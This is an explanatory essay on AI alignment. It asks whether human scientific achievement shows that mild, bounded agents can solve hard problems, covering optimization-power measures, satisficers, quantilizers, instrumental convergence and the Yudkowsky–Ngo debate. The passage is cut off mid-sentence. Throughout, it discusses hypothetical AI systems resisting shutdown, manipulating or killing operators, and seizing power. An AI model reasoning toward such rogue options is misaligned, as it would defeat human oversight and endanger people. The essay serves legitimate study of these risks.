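# What human scientific and engineering achievement reveals about the optimization hard problems require

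## Optimization, mildness and why scientists are used as evidence

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers and users intend. One of its older arguments is about whether an AI system could do difficult work, such as curing a disease or inventing a new energy source, without also seizing resources and disabling the people who might interfere. Nobody can yet test this on a system far more capable than people, so researchers look to human scientists and engineers, who have a long record of solving hard problems.

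Most of the people who worked on splitting the atom, landing on the Moon and mapping the human genome drew a salary, answered to somebody and went home in the evening. No physicist tried to take control of the world's resources to get the answer sooner. Some alignment researchers conclude that bounded, norm-following agents can solve hard problems, and that engineers could build AI on the same pattern. Others think the comparison is misleading, since people may behave well only because of limits that an AI would not share. Both sides rely on a few technical terms, and much of their disagreement is about what those terms mean.

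### Counting optimization in bits

Optimization means searching among possible actions or designs for ones that score high on some measure, so that the result falls in a small part of what was possible. The best-known way of putting a number on it comes from Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI alignment, proposed ranking all possible outcomes by preference, counting those at least as good as the one that came about, and dividing by the total. The smaller the fraction, the stronger the optimization. Because these fractions quickly become tiny, he took the base-two logarithm of the reciprocal, which gives an answer in bits:

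bits = log₂ (number of possible outcomes ÷ number at least as good as the one achieved)

Suppose a chemist has 1,024 candidate compounds and wants the one that best kills a bacterium. If she finds the best, only 1 in 1,024 is as good, and since 1,024 is ten twos multiplied together, her result took 10 bits of selection. If she finds the 32nd best, 32 in 1,024 are at least as good, which is 1 in 32, or 5 bits. Each extra bit halves the share of possibilities that would have done as well. *How to measure optimisation power* gives the example of a one-in-a-million result, which takes 19.9 bits. In a blind search, each extra bit also doubles the expected number of tries, so a 40-bit result would take about a trillion.

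The number of bits depends on the starting point. Suppose the chemist's training had already led her to ignore all but 64 sensible compounds, including the best one. Measured against a random pick from the full list, her choice still took 10 bits, but she supplied only 6 of them. The teachers and journals that narrowed the list supplied the other 4. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a review of rival proposals, makes the starting point explicit as a default distribution over what would happen if the agent did not act. Nobody knows that distribution for a Moon landing, and Yudkowsky concedes that nobody can calculate the exact figure for the vast majority of real problems. He offers the measure as a standard to reason with.

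Readers of his post raised two further complaints. The first was that the formula leaves out the number of trials and the effort spent, so it may reflect the size of the problem more than the quality of the search. The second was that wealth and power also let people reach unlikely goals, and the formula does not separate them from intelligence. Both complaints matter for the history of science, where many narrow results took large budgets and a long series of failed experiments.

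The bit count also doesn't measure the searcher's character. A person who insists on the very best of 1,024 options exerts 10 bits of optimization, while a person who would happily take any of the best 1,024 out of roughly a billion exerts about 20. In this sense someone who settles can optimize far more strongly than someone who insists on the best, and a very impressive result doesn't prove that a relentless agent produced it.

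### Maximizers, consequentialists and the pink car

A maximizer is an agent that always takes the option it expects to score highest, even when another would be good enough. The philosopher Christian Tarsney gives the standard formal definition in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and in every situation the agent follows a strategy whose probability-weighted average of those numbers is at least as high as any other strategy's. Tarsney treats the claim that an agent fits this definition as a substantive assumption. He is sceptical of the common argument that any sufficiently optimized agent will fit it because agents that do not fit it expose themselves to sure losses.

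"Consequentialist" is a looser term. A consequentialist agent chooses actions based on the outcomes they lead to, and finds another way when one is blocked. A commuter who takes a detour when her road is closed is a consequentialist about getting home, and she stops when she arrives. Much of the argument about scientists concerns people who, like her, are persistent and ingenious but show no sign of maximizing.

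Mild optimization means pursuing a goal only as hard as needed, without searching for extreme ways to raise the score further. Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an article on a reference site about alignment, gives the standard example, in which someone asks a powerful AI to paint one car pink. A mild optimizer would paint one car and stop, while an AI that optimizes harder might fill whole galaxies with pink cars. A companion article, Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, considers a request to paint all cars pink and lists smaller-scale failures. The AI might paint the cars white and shine pink light on them, because white paint is cheaper. It might paint everything in the world pink, to be sure of including every object that could count as a car. Or it might build self-replicating machines that keep going after the last car is painted.

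In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell's general reason for expecting such results. When a score depends on only some of the variables a system controls, the system will often push the others to extreme values, and people may care about one of them. Stronger optimization is more likely to exploit whatever the score left out.

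Telling the AI to change as little as possible along the way may not fix this, because it could still be a maximizer whose target is now the smallest possible change. It might freeze everything within reach, or alter people's brains so that nobody notices the new paint. Arbital describes the goal as an AI that gets its side effects fairly low and then stops trying to reduce them.

Mildness can have different causes. Taylor and colleagues observed that many AI systems of their day were mild optimizers because they lacked resources and capabilities, and warned that this would become harder to rely on as systems improved. Game designers impose mildness from outside by restricting how far ahead a computer opponent may search, so that people can enjoy playing it. An agent could also be mild by disposition, and stay so when it had the means to push harder. Nobody could tell which of these causes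 applied just by watching a chess program make a modest move, and the same is true of watching a modest scientist.

### Why a ceiling on the goal does not make an agent mild

Capping the AI's score, an obvious remedy, does not limit the resources it will use to make success more likely. For example, the AI could get 1 point if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, so that a second pink car adds nothing to its score. Its expected score then equals its probability of success, which can never reach 1, so a plan with a 0.9999 chance of producing a pink car beats a plan with a 0.999 chance. Another coat of paint, a guard on the garage, or a second car in case the first one burns might add a further 9. According to Arbital, if using more energy always slightly improves the AI's prospects, the AI has reason to use all the energy it can reach.

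The next idea is to put the threshold on the agent's expectations. The economist Herbert Simon coined the word "satisficing" for accepting the first option that meets a set standard. A satisficing AI might accept any plan with at least a 0.95 chance of success. That rule permits mild behaviour but does not require it, since a plan with a 0.99999999 chance also qualifies. The AI's choice then depends on the order in which it considers plans. Taylor and colleagues imagine a clever system instructed to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with 99.9% confidence. The first plan it considers might be to make as many paperclips as is physically possible, and it would adopt that plan because it probably meets the standard.

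Stuart Armstrong extended the argument in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011). Suppose a satisficer can rewrite its own code or build other agents. A maximizer with the same goal would do at least as well in expectation, because whenever their choices differ, the maximizer has picked the better one. Becoming a maximizer is therefore an easy way for the satisficer to meet its standard, and may be much easier than working out a complicated plan of its own.

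A commenter on Armstrong's post gave an example in which a satisficer can meet its target only by becoming a maximizer. Sally, a satisficer, wants an expected 9 paperclips. On a game show, she gets 8 if she loses a coin toss. If she wins, the host first offers her 9, and if she declines, he gives her 10. Sally knows that she would accept the 9 because it meets her standard, so her expected total is ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which falls short. If she became a maximizer before the coin landed, she would hold out for the 10, and her expected total would be ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9.

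Armstrong's title slightly overstates his general argument. Outside contrived cases like Sally's, a satisficer has no objection to becoming a maximizer, but no preference for it either. Critics in the comments argued that he had set the problem up unfairly, because a true satisficer would value having about 9 paperclips and count a flood of them as a failure. Armstrong answered that such an agent is just a maximizer with a bounded utility function. It therefore still has the problem of the capped score, since it can always try to become more certain that it has the right number. The remaining difficulty, according to Arbital, is that satisficing is consistent but not "reflectively stable", because a satisficer approves of its own way of thinking but also of other ways. The same article compares this to a sufficiently clever person who wants to avoid unreasonable effort and so might start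 building an AI to do the work.

Jessica Taylor proposed a design meant to avoid this, called a quantilizer. It ranks actions by how well they are likely to work and picks at random from, say, the top 1%. That is about 6.6 bits of optimization beyond ordinary behaviour. Picking from the top 1% can raise the probability of any particular action by at most a factor of 100, so an act of sabotage that would almost never occur by default stays rare. According to Taylor and colleagues, the main weakness is in choosing the pool of ordinary actions. A random pick from that pool has to be safe, but its top 1% has to contain something that solves the problem.

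The history of science is evidence about AI design because it can indicate how much optimization hard problems require. If the top 1% of ordinary human research plans were enough to produce a vaccine, a mild AI such as a quantilizer might produce one by drawing on those plans. If the vaccine needed 40 bits of optimization beyond ordinary practice, the quantilizer would fall far short, and its designers would feel pressure to make it optimize harder.

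### Instrumental convergence

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals will want the same means. Omohundro (2008) introduced it with a chess-playing robot that, without special precautions, would resist being turned off because it could not play chess while off. The robot would also gain from more computing power and, as *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds, from money to buy chess books and hire tutors. Similarly, an agent with almost any goal will do better if it keeps running, keeps its goal, and has more resources and better reasoning. Bostrom (2012) generalized this in *The Superintelligent Will*, arguing that some means raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. If that is right, an AI could seek power over people without any malice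 toward them, as a means to a goal as harmless as playing chess.

Human behaviour is the basis for one of the main objections to drawing alarming conclusions from this. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates two claims that Bostrom joins, that certain means would help most goals and that agents will therefore pursue them. Thorstad says that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, other people's welfare and the rule of law. Even fewer people seek control over all humanity, and he thinks this is partly because they fear failure and partly because most find the prospect unappealing in itself. An argument for catastrophe has to show that AI systems would pursue power to that extreme degree, and he thinks the leading arguments have not.

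Thorstad also objects to the mathematical argument. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that if one reshuffles an agent's rewards among the possible states of the world in every way, keeping options open beats closing them at least as often as the reverse. Shutdown closes every option, so it tends to do worse. Thorstad replies that an agent acts on the values it has, and that one cannot directly infer much about what it will do from counting the reshuffled versions.

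The bank example is good evidence that an agent can see that something would be useful and still not pursue it. It is weaker evidence about what a newly built AI would do, because something gave Thorstad his scruples, and an AI may or may not acquire similar ones. Bostrom makes the related point that human minds that seem very different to us form a small cluster in the space of possible minds. A thousand well-behaved scientists are therefore closer to one example than to a thousand independent ones.

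Tarsney's results suggest another reason for caution in drawing conclusions from the human record. He finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals, but he also shows that an agent's options often cannot be ranked by power unless we know what the agent wants. The idea predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. A chemist choosing between two grant proposals has no such chance, and almost no one else in the history of science has had one. We would expect her to show restraint whether she had good values or only lacked the opportunity to gain power.

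### Two questions for the historical record

One question is how much optimization human achievements took and where it came from. The bits of optimization behind a discovery might come from one mind searching hard toward a fixed goal. Some researchers have this picture in mind when they describe hard tasks, which have huge search spaces and unforeseen obstacles. The bits might also come from many people each searching a little, from instruments and funding, or from luck.

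The other is what restrained the people who did the work. They may have cared about things besides the result, or colleagues and laws may have held them in check. They may also have lacked the speed, money and reach to do anything else.

If great discoveries took only modest optimization from any one agent, a mild AI might be able to match them, and the source of human restraint would matter less. If they took a great deal, the main question is whether the scientists would have stayed restrained had they been far more capable.

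## The view that discovery comes from goal-directed search and people are safe because they are weak

Some alignment researchers think that great discoveries take a strong search toward a fixed goal, and that a mind able to search that well is dangerous unless something holds it back. On this view, scientists seem harmless largely because people are weak. *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes of Training* (2024) makes the most systematic case for the first half of this view. Peter Barnett and Jeremy Gillen wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, but they present the views as their own.

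### Why hard tasks call for new routes

A hard task, in their sense, has a huge search space and very few solutions. People can describe success but not the steps to it, and the obstacles along the way are new and varied. Their examples include the Manhattan Project, the Apollo programme, the Human Genome Project and the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. They have in mind an AI that would do nearly all the work on such a project. If it made research 30 times faster, people would do about one thirtieth of the work and the AI the other 97%.

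They use a cake to explain the difference between describing steps and describing success. A baker with an exact recipe follows the steps, while a baker told only to "make a cake" has to work them out. Nobody can write out the steps for curing cancer, so the instruction has to describe the result, such as a treatment that removes every cancer cell and leaves the patient unharmed.

The obstacles are also hard to predict. An engineer designing a fusion rocket may test a supplier's steel, find that it fails, and have to renegotiate or switch suppliers. Each discovery changes what the team should do next, which limits how much work it can do in parallel.

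Rules written in advance cope badly when the problem changes. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* compares two tic-tac-toe players. One looks up its move in a table that covers every position. The other uses minimax, an algorithm that works through the possible continuations and picks the move with the best guaranteed result. They play identically until the rules change so that three in a row loses. The minimax player then still plays perfectly, but the table player loses to almost anyone.

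The size of a rulebook for a project depends on how the obstacles are connected. Suppose a project meets 20 obstacles, each of which can take 10 forms. If the right response to each form never depends on earlier events, the rulebook needs 200 entries. If it depends on everything that came before, the rulebook needs more than 10²⁰. An agent that waits to see each obstacle has to work out only 20 responses. Barnett and Gillen cite this saving in computation as a reason to expect capable AI systems to plan on the spot. They add that a rulebook doesn't help with an entirely new kind of obstacle. Much laboratory work is closer to the 200-entry case because standard protocols cover it, but that work is rarely what makes a project hard.

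Barnett and Gillen conclude that anything that succeeds at a hard task must be able to recognise which actions lead to the outcome and find new routes when obstacles appear. An AI that has got past a hundred varied obstacles will probably get past another of the same general kind. They call such an AI approximately consequentialist, and stress "approximately" because its ability to recover may be limited. A walking robot, for example, may recover from a gentle poke but not from a hard shove. They think people are consequentialist enough "to radically reshape our world", even though people often give up before they succeed.

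### A formal definition of a consequentialist goal

Barnett and Gillen define a consequentialist goal with mutual information, which measures in bits how much learning one thing reduces our uncertainty about another:

MI(a₀..ₜ ; g | sₜ..ₜ₊ₖ) ≤ ε

Here a₀..ₜ stands for the agent's early actions, sₜ..ₜ₊ₖ for the state of the world over a short later period, g for whether the agent achieved its goal, and ε for a small number. The vertical bar means "given that we already know". In words, once we know the state of the world in that later period, learning the agent's early actions tells us almost nothing more about whether it achieved its goal.

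A constraint on behaviour, c, has the opposite property:

MI(sₜ..ₜ₊ₖ ; c | a₀..ₜ, s₀..ₜ) ≤ ε

Once we know what the agent did and the circumstances at the time, we learn almost nothing more about whether it obeyed the constraint by looking at what happened later.

If a chemist's goal is to have a compound that kills a certain bacterium, anyone who can see that the compound exists and works knows that she has succeeded, and learning how she made it adds 0 bits of information about her success. If half the laboratories that end up with the compound stole it, seeing it on a laboratory's shelf leaves one bit of uncertainty about whether that laboratory kept the rule "do not steal". A record of what its staff did removes that uncertainty, and seeing the compound then adds no information about whether the laboratory kept the rule.

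Most real aims combine the two. Winning at chess means reaching checkmate by legal moves, and a scientist may want a cure but refuse to fake data. The definition sorts goals by type, regardless of how hard anyone pursues them, so a lazy student's wish for a degree meets it just as a dictator's wish for an empire does. Anyone making the argument about obstacles therefore has to show how hard someone must pursue a goal for the argument to hold.

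Barnett and Gillen suggest calculating the information from the standpoint of an outside observer with an approximate model of the AI. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, either by watching behaviour or by looking for goals inside a system. If they are right, two observers with different models of the same laboratory could disagree about its goals without either being mistaken. Barnett and Gillen's practical prediction could still be tested, because anyone can check whether an agent gets past the next obstacle. But it would be harder to say how much goal-directedness a particular discovery took, which is what people want to know when they compare scientists with AI systems.

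### What they concede about constraints

Barnett and Gillen write that "constraints on behavior are not ruled out" for a capable agent, and they list several that people have, including disgust, fear of heights and the moral prohibition on killing.

Barnett and Gillen worry that a simple constraint will fail against a clever search. Someone forbidden to say anything false can still mislead people by choosing which truths to tell. A ban on recognisably murderous actions would not slow down a determined murderer, which is why the law defines murder by outcome, intent and causal influence. The constraints that hold up best tend to refer to outcomes too, such as whether the listener's beliefs became less true. Barnett and Gillen think such constraints are possible but hard to specify, because an agent searching for ways to reach its goal will tend to find the loopholes.

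The good behaviour of scientists is compatible with their argument, since they accept that one agent can want a cure and also refuse to hurt people to get it. They doubt that current training methods would produce such an agent, because training rewards behaviour, and many different goals would produce the same behaviour during training. The refusal to hurt people would also have to survive a long project in which the AI keeps learning, as scientists on the Manhattan Project did when they invented Monte Carlo methods, which estimate quantities by random sampling. The history of human science has little direct bearing on these claims about how engineers make AI systems.

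### Yudkowsky's replies to Ngo

In September 2021 Yudkowsky debated the question with Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, in a written conversation moderated by Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares. Ngo suggested that evolution had done very little to fit human brains for science and a great deal to fit them for gaining power, so an AI trained mainly on science might become very good at it long before it became good at taking over the world. Yudkowsky gave several answers, but later asked readers not to present any of them as his main argument, because he had given them in response to Ngo's particular doubts.

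One answer, from Yudkowsky, was that the general abilities that help with mathematics or science would by default also help with manipulating people. His analogy was that nobody would expect to train an excellent driver of red cars that lacked the basic ability to drive blue ones.

Yudkowsky said that humans "contain fragments of consequentialism", and that what they do works only insofar as those fragments approximate the real thing. If a person can find food in two very different environments, something in her must be searching for actions that lead to food. The fragments also have to fit together. Suppose a trader swaps five apples for another item, that item for two oranges, and the oranges for four apples. Each trade may have looked reasonable, but he has lost an apple. Yudkowsky thinks that difficult work forces an agent to stop undermining itself like this, and that its plans then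 increasingly resemble those of a consistent goal-pursuer.

If that is right, a scientist's distractions and inconsistencies did not contribute to her success. But Ngo noted that people, who are roughly human-level consequentialists, have many traits that seem odd on Yudkowsky's account. He took this to suggest that an AI at a similar level could also have such traits, including ones that make it safer.

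Ngo also hoped that an AI could do science while having little to do with the world. Yudkowsky replied that designing an experiment is planning. A scientist looks for a setup whose results will depend on which hypothesis is true. If two hypotheses are equally likely, an experiment yields 1 bit of information when they predict opposite results and the measurement is reliable, and 0 bits when they predict the same result. To choose well, the scientist has to imagine possible actions, predict what each would cause, and pick the one with the most useful consequences, as in any other planning. Whether this also gives researchers a motive to gather resources is a separate question.

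Ngo agreed that the underlying abilities matter more than the amount of influence on the world, but he still thought that training could give an agent a little or a lot of the ability to reason about its effects. Yudkowsky compared this to asking people in the 16th century for a single mRNA vaccine, which would be nearly as hard as asking for a hundred million because the hard part is being able to make one at all.

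He also conceded that not every intellectual achievement requires a dangerous mind. He thought it plausible that someone could build a superhuman prover of formal theorems that was not an agent in the worrying sense, even though human mathematicians pursue goals when they prove one result on the way to another. He accepted that analysing data from a particle collider that the AI had neither built nor run would be less dangerous than doing active science. But he thought these safer kinds of work would not be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

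Yudkowsky's example of a great scientist was John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped to found game theory and worked on the atomic bomb. Yudkowsky pointed out that von Neumann applied his intelligence beyond technical work and formed political opinions. Von Neumann also knew about utility functions and helped to generalize them. The example supports Yudkowsky's claim that great technical ability tends to come with wider understanding. But von Neumann's wider understanding didn't lead him to seek control of the world, and he spent much of his career advising the American government. We can't tell from one man whether that was because of his values or his circumstances.

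### What a harmless discovery is evidence of

When Ngo raised ways people fall short of consequentialism, Yudkowsky answered that "humans are broken things". If minds that worked even worse could have built computers, he said, those minds would be having the conversation instead. On this view, people are close to the least capable creatures that could have developed advanced technology. Yudkowsky also warned that people have many peculiarities that engineers may fail to reproduce in an AI, even if they try.

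A person who cured a disease without hurting anyone did so with human instincts, in one body, during a working life of a few decades, and among other people about as capable as she was. Any of these might explain why she did no harm, and none of them necessarily comes with the ability to find cures. The historical record therefore seems to be evidence about people in such circumstances, and much weaker evidence about problem solvers in general.

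This view is reasonable, but people have made vaccines, so making one cannot require more goal-directedness than a group of people can have. An AI with that same degree of goal-directedness would not be dangerous merely because it could make a vaccine. An argument that it would be dangerous needs another reason, such as its greater speed or lack of human instincts. The view must also be testable, since its defenders could attribute the harmlessness of any number of scientists to their circumstances. Evidence that people who gain unusual power usually remain restrained would weaken it, while evidence that they usually do not would support it.

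### Wanting and success

Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a similar argument in terms of wanting. *Resources for Chapter 3*, the online supplement to its third chapter, states the central claim that building AIs that can do sufficiently impressive things will tend to make them want things. Wanting here means reliably steering the world toward certain outcomes, anticipating obstacles and adapting when conditions change, and it doesn't imply human feelings.

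Another supplement, *The Road to Wanting*, discusses why natural selection repeatedly produced this behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that wanting is an effective way to get things done. They consider "wantlike" behaviour an integral part of steering the world successfully, and they find it even in amoebas and thermostats, though not in a rock rolling downhill.

Defining wanting by behaviour avoids a long argument about whether machines have inner desires. It also means that success at difficult work nearly implies wanting, since much of that work consists of anticipating obstacles and adapting to them. Cancer researchers want a cure in this sense, and so would an AI that found one. But if a thermostat has a rudimentary version of wanting, wanting can be harmless, and the danger must depend on how strongly an agent wants something, how widely it searches and what it wants. Success at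 a hard task is good evidence about the first two but little evidence about the third.

### From finding new routes to causing harm

Soares used an analogy to explain how an AI's ability to get past obstacles could turn against people. He compared a plan that reaches a distant, narrow target to a laser that has to refocus in fog and redirect itself when it meets a mirror. Shutting the AI down scatters the beam as fog does, and changing its goals deflects it as a mirror does. The AI's designers want a plan that corrects for every disturbance except the ones they cause. Yudkowsky thought this was a good analogy, and it illustrates why he expects a useful AI to also resist control by default.

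Ngo suggested that training could perhaps produce an AI that spends 99% of its time on the problem and only 1% on how to manipulate the people who will carry out its plan. Yudkowsky replied that an AI able to design nanotechnology would be lethal even if it spent only 1% of its thinking on how to kill its operators. He also doubted that the AI's thinking would divide neatly into parts that people consider good and bad.

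Earlier in the same conversation, Ngo had suggested an AI that only writes plans for hypothetical situations. Yudkowsky accepted that this might be somewhat safer, but argued that if someone gave it a description of the real world as the hypothetical, it would produce a plan for the real world with no change to its internal workings. Soares made the related point that a business plan that brought wealth to almost anyone who followed it, whatever competitors did, would be powerful even if no agent had written it.

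These exchanges support the claim that a strong planner could do harm, but they don't show that it would. Yudkowsky's own analogy allows for a driver that can drive blue cars and refuses to, and he treats this as something to aim for. Real chemists who can make a medicine can often make a poison too, but they almost never use one on anybody. To get from ability to danger, the argument needs a further premise about what the agent will want. Barnett and Gillen supply one when they argue that training on behaviour leaves the AI's goals uncertain. Much of the case depends on that premise, and an argument about how discoveries happen cannot establish it.

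### Where the danger would begin

Ngo asked what separates human-level chess players from human-level colonisers of the galaxy. Chess programs search hard for winning moves and harm nobody, so strong search toward a goal isn't always dangerous. He has also asked why, if an AI able to cure cancer would be dangerous, the danger would not start with AI systems that can do tasks half as hard, or only with those that can do tasks twice or ten times as hard. The same reasoning about search and obstacles seems to apply to founding a company, curing cancer and conquering the galaxy.

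Yudkowsky said there was no very simple answer, but that part of it was generality, which comes from the ability to learn new domains. Natural selection never trained people to fly into space, but they do. No other animal searches for iron ore and smelts it, although many would benefit from iron claws. Beavers build dams with specialized abilities, and an AI might conceivably build nanotechnology the same way, but Yudkowsky doubted that such an AI would be the easiest kind to build.

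The danger also depends on how much contact a system has with the world. A chess program considers only positions on a board, so it never considers bribing the opponent. A program that ranks molecules by how well they bind to a protein is nearly as isolated. One that runs a whole drug development programme has to deal with hospitals, suppliers and regulators, and its search could include ways to get around them. This helps explain why some tasks are riskier than others of equal difficulty, and it fits Yudkowsky's concession about theorem-proving, but it doesn't establish the level at which the danger begins.

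Soares predicted a fairly sharp change once AI systems can make sufficiently deep and focused plans, though he acknowledged that others found this unlikely. Yudkowsky expected less than five years to pass between roughly human-level AI and AI that could destroy the world if someone ran it with more computing power. The exact threshold makes little practical difference if the gap is that short, but with a longer gap people could get a great deal of useful research out of AI systems before reaching it, as Ngo hoped.

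Yudkowsky also has a higher level of difficulty in mind than Barnett and Gillen do. He was thinking about a pivotal act, a feat that would prevent anyone else from unleashing a catastrophic AI, and he thought this would take engineering noticeably beyond human ability. No human achievement reaches that level, so the record of science can test his view only indirectly. Barnett and Gillen have in mind projects like the Manhattan Project, and they say that the danger does not require a superintelligent AI. They also accept that difficulty and goal-directedness both come in degrees. People have completed several of the projects they list, so the history of those projects more directly tests how much goal-directed search such work takes.

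## The view that human scientists show bounded agents can solve hard problems

Other researchers draw a more hopeful lesson from the same projects. The people who built the atomic bomb and mapped the genome got tired, had several goals at once and followed many rules, so people can solve hard problems without being maximizers. An AI might work in a similar way. Defenders of this view have to explain how an AI could have great scientific ability without an equally great drive for power, and how an agent with some drive for power could still turn down chances to gain it.

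### What evolution selected for

In 2021, Ngo suggested to Yudkowsky that an AI could become very good at science before it was good at taking over the world. He argued that our ancestors evolved in harsh surroundings and in groups where seeking power was an advantage and doing physics was not, yet evolution still produced Einstein's brain. Ngo concluded that it should be significantly easier to build an AI with Einstein's scientific ability than one equally talented at taking over the world.

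He later illustrated this by asking whether someone watching evolution would have expected the first animals that took over the world to have already solved the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers. Humans had not, because human intelligence, though general, is better suited to building civilizations than to mathematics.

Ngo thought other parts of human history had also favoured agency, by which he roughly meant having large-scale motivations and being able to pursue them for a long time. Genes pass on very little of what parents have learned, so each child has to learn about the world from scratch, and this made people better at unfamiliar tasks. People also had to spend their days surviving, while a neural network can spend its training on mathematics. Yudkowsky accepted both points. Ngo counted GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as some evidence for his view because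 it could do a range of reasoning tasks without being very agentic. He said he would have been significantly less optimistic if language models had needed training to act in complex environments before they could learn to reason.

Yudkowsky replied that science and conquest have more in common than Ngo realised. Ngo answered that there is also a bias in the other direction, because people who don't know how different abilities work tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky granted this, and said that someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears would assume any creature that could see could also hear.

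The human example supports both views. Human brains evolved for hunting and group politics, yet people learned relativity without evolving further for it, so at least some of the ability behind politics also works for physics. If that ability transfers as easily in the other direction, an AI trained on physics might pick up politics quickly. Ngo's argument is stronger on motivation. People may want power largely because wanting it helped their ancestors, and an AI trained on physics would not have that history.

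### How long an agent can stay on course

The AI scientist Ngo had in mind is trained on experiments that last a few hours or days and becomes very good at finding patterns in the data. If it runs for a week or a month, it forgets what it is doing, because long-term memory is a separate skill that nobody trained. Such a system could do a lot of science but could not carry out a years-long plan for conquest.

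Yudkowsky replied by citing Transformer-XL, a language model. As he remembered it, the model trained on about 380 tokens of text at a time (a token is a word or part of one) and then handled about 4,000. Ngo said a tenfold increase in length did not surprise him and a hundredfold one would surprise him a little. For example, a system trained on three-day tasks would stay on course for about a month with a tenfold increase and for most of a year with a hundredfold one. The safety of Ngo's scientist depends heavily on the size of this increase, which researchers can measure.

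### Work that people can judge on its merits

Ngo thought mathematics was much closer to pattern recognition than running a company was, because a chief executive needs motivation, long-term memory and coherence over long periods. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman build a larger argument on a similar contrast in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*. They call a goal short-term if people can judge the result on its own merits, as they can with a bridge design, software or a scientific paper. They call a leader's strategy long-term because nobody can assess it with confidence until it has been carried out.

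Barak and Edelman expect most of AI's power to come from short-term work. They argue that an AI that does only such work cannot, by design, have a goal like taking over the world. They accept that someone may also build AI systems that plan over years, but doubt that these would have much advantage over people using short-term AI, because large societies are chaotic. Beyond some point in the future, they argue, a brilliant forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb, so extra intelligence stops helping. A chess program may sacrifice its queen after searching an enormous tree of moves and replies, but they think plans that intricate are far less useful in a world that is so hard to predict.

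As evidence, they cite the scores of Swedish men on army entrance tests. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees about 0.85 above, and mayors about 0.6 above, although the chief executives earned three times as much as the doctors. This evidence is weak because the scores show who gets these jobs, but little about what much greater intelligence would achieve in them. Chief executives' average scores also rose with firm size, from about 0.4 in the smallest firms to 0.85 in the largest, which suggests that intelligence helps leaders too.

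Barak and Edelman's division of labour also has a drawback for hard tasks. When each discovery changes what the team should do next, people would have to keep revising the plan. Barnett and Gillen had in mind an AI that does about 97% of the work, and the short-term approach could match that only if people could make all the long-range decisions in the remaining 3%. That may be possible, since many scientists spend most of their time on work that a colleague can check within days.

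### Degrees of goal-directedness

An agent that plans ahead may still be far from a maximizer. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022), a list of objections to the argument that AI threatens human survival, describes a spectrum that begins with a thermostat. A better thermostat might also control the windows. A system much further along the spectrum will do anything to keep a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit, including rebuilding the house, buying research and running a mining empire. Real maximization takes more computation than any physical system can do, so everything that exists, including people, falls short of it. Grace calls such systems pseudo-agents.

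In her view, a system can make an outcome much more likely without taking every opportunity to bring it about. She imagines a household robot built from a huge number of reflexes, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. It might tidy the house reliably without ever looking for a strange new way to do it. This robot would do badly on a hard task for the reasons Barnett and Gillen give, since nobody can write reflexes for unforeseen obstacles. In her other example, which is closer to a scientist, an AI might make strategic plans and forecasts for Walmart as a good employee would, and never consider manipulating everyone's brains because that isn't part of the behaviour it learned.

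Yudkowsky expects hard work to push an agent toward consistency. Grace doubts that this pressure must lead to a maximizer. She gives the example of an agent that prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. The agent notices that its view of oranges and pears is inconsistent, so it decides to value them equally. It still prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears and pears to apples, so it is as inconsistent as before. She isn't sure how common such failed repairs would be. More broadly, she argues that the pressure toward consistency has a finite strength, and that nobody has measured it or found out how much consistency would be dangerous.

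She also points out that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who advance the company in unforeseen ways. If strongly goal-directed AI systems caused unwelcome side effects, customers would have a reason to buy less goal-directed ones. How far ahead a goal reaches also matters. Someone who mainly wants to win the timed chess game in front of her should not spend the time gathering resources to become a better player. People have goals that reach years ahead but rarely a hundred years, so she thinks there may be limited demand for AI systems that plan further than that.

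Grace concedes a point that makes the example of human scientists less reassuring. She thinks people may not be very far along the spectrum, but are already enough like maximizers to be alarming. An AI with the drive of an ambitious politician and much more ability could threaten people without being a perfect maximizer. Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, argue that existing work already answers her objections or that a slightly different version of the argument avoids them. Her concession allows one such version, which starts from human levels of goal-directedness.

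She replies to that version that human power comes mostly from society. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with von Neumann's help, so we shouldn't expect an AI somewhat more capable than one person to match what a whole society can do.

### Refusing an option instead of wanting the right outcome

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Carlsmith argues that if an AI pursues long-term goals and gets a chance to seize power, its safety depends mainly on whether it rejects "rogue" options, such as resisting shutdown or taking over. It need not share people's vision of the distant future. He wants the AI to judge rogue options as actions, much as an honest person judges a lie. Someone with a rule against lying won't tell a lie now even if refusing will lead her to tell five later, because she isn't trying to minimize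 the number of lies.

He describes such a rule as a filter. An honest person makes sure that what she says is honest enough and then thinks about her other aims, rather than looking for the most honest possible sentence. Likewise, a chemist who wants a cure and won't fake data rules out some experiments but can search hard among the rest, so she can exert many bits of optimization and still be safe in this respect.

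Carlsmith lists four things that determine whether an AI will go rogue. They are how satisfied it is with its best ordinary option (S), how much it would value the power it could gain (A), how much it would dislike failing (F) and how much it dislikes the method itself (I). He does not combine them in a formula, but a simple one shows how they interact. If p is the chance of success, the AI goes rogue when:

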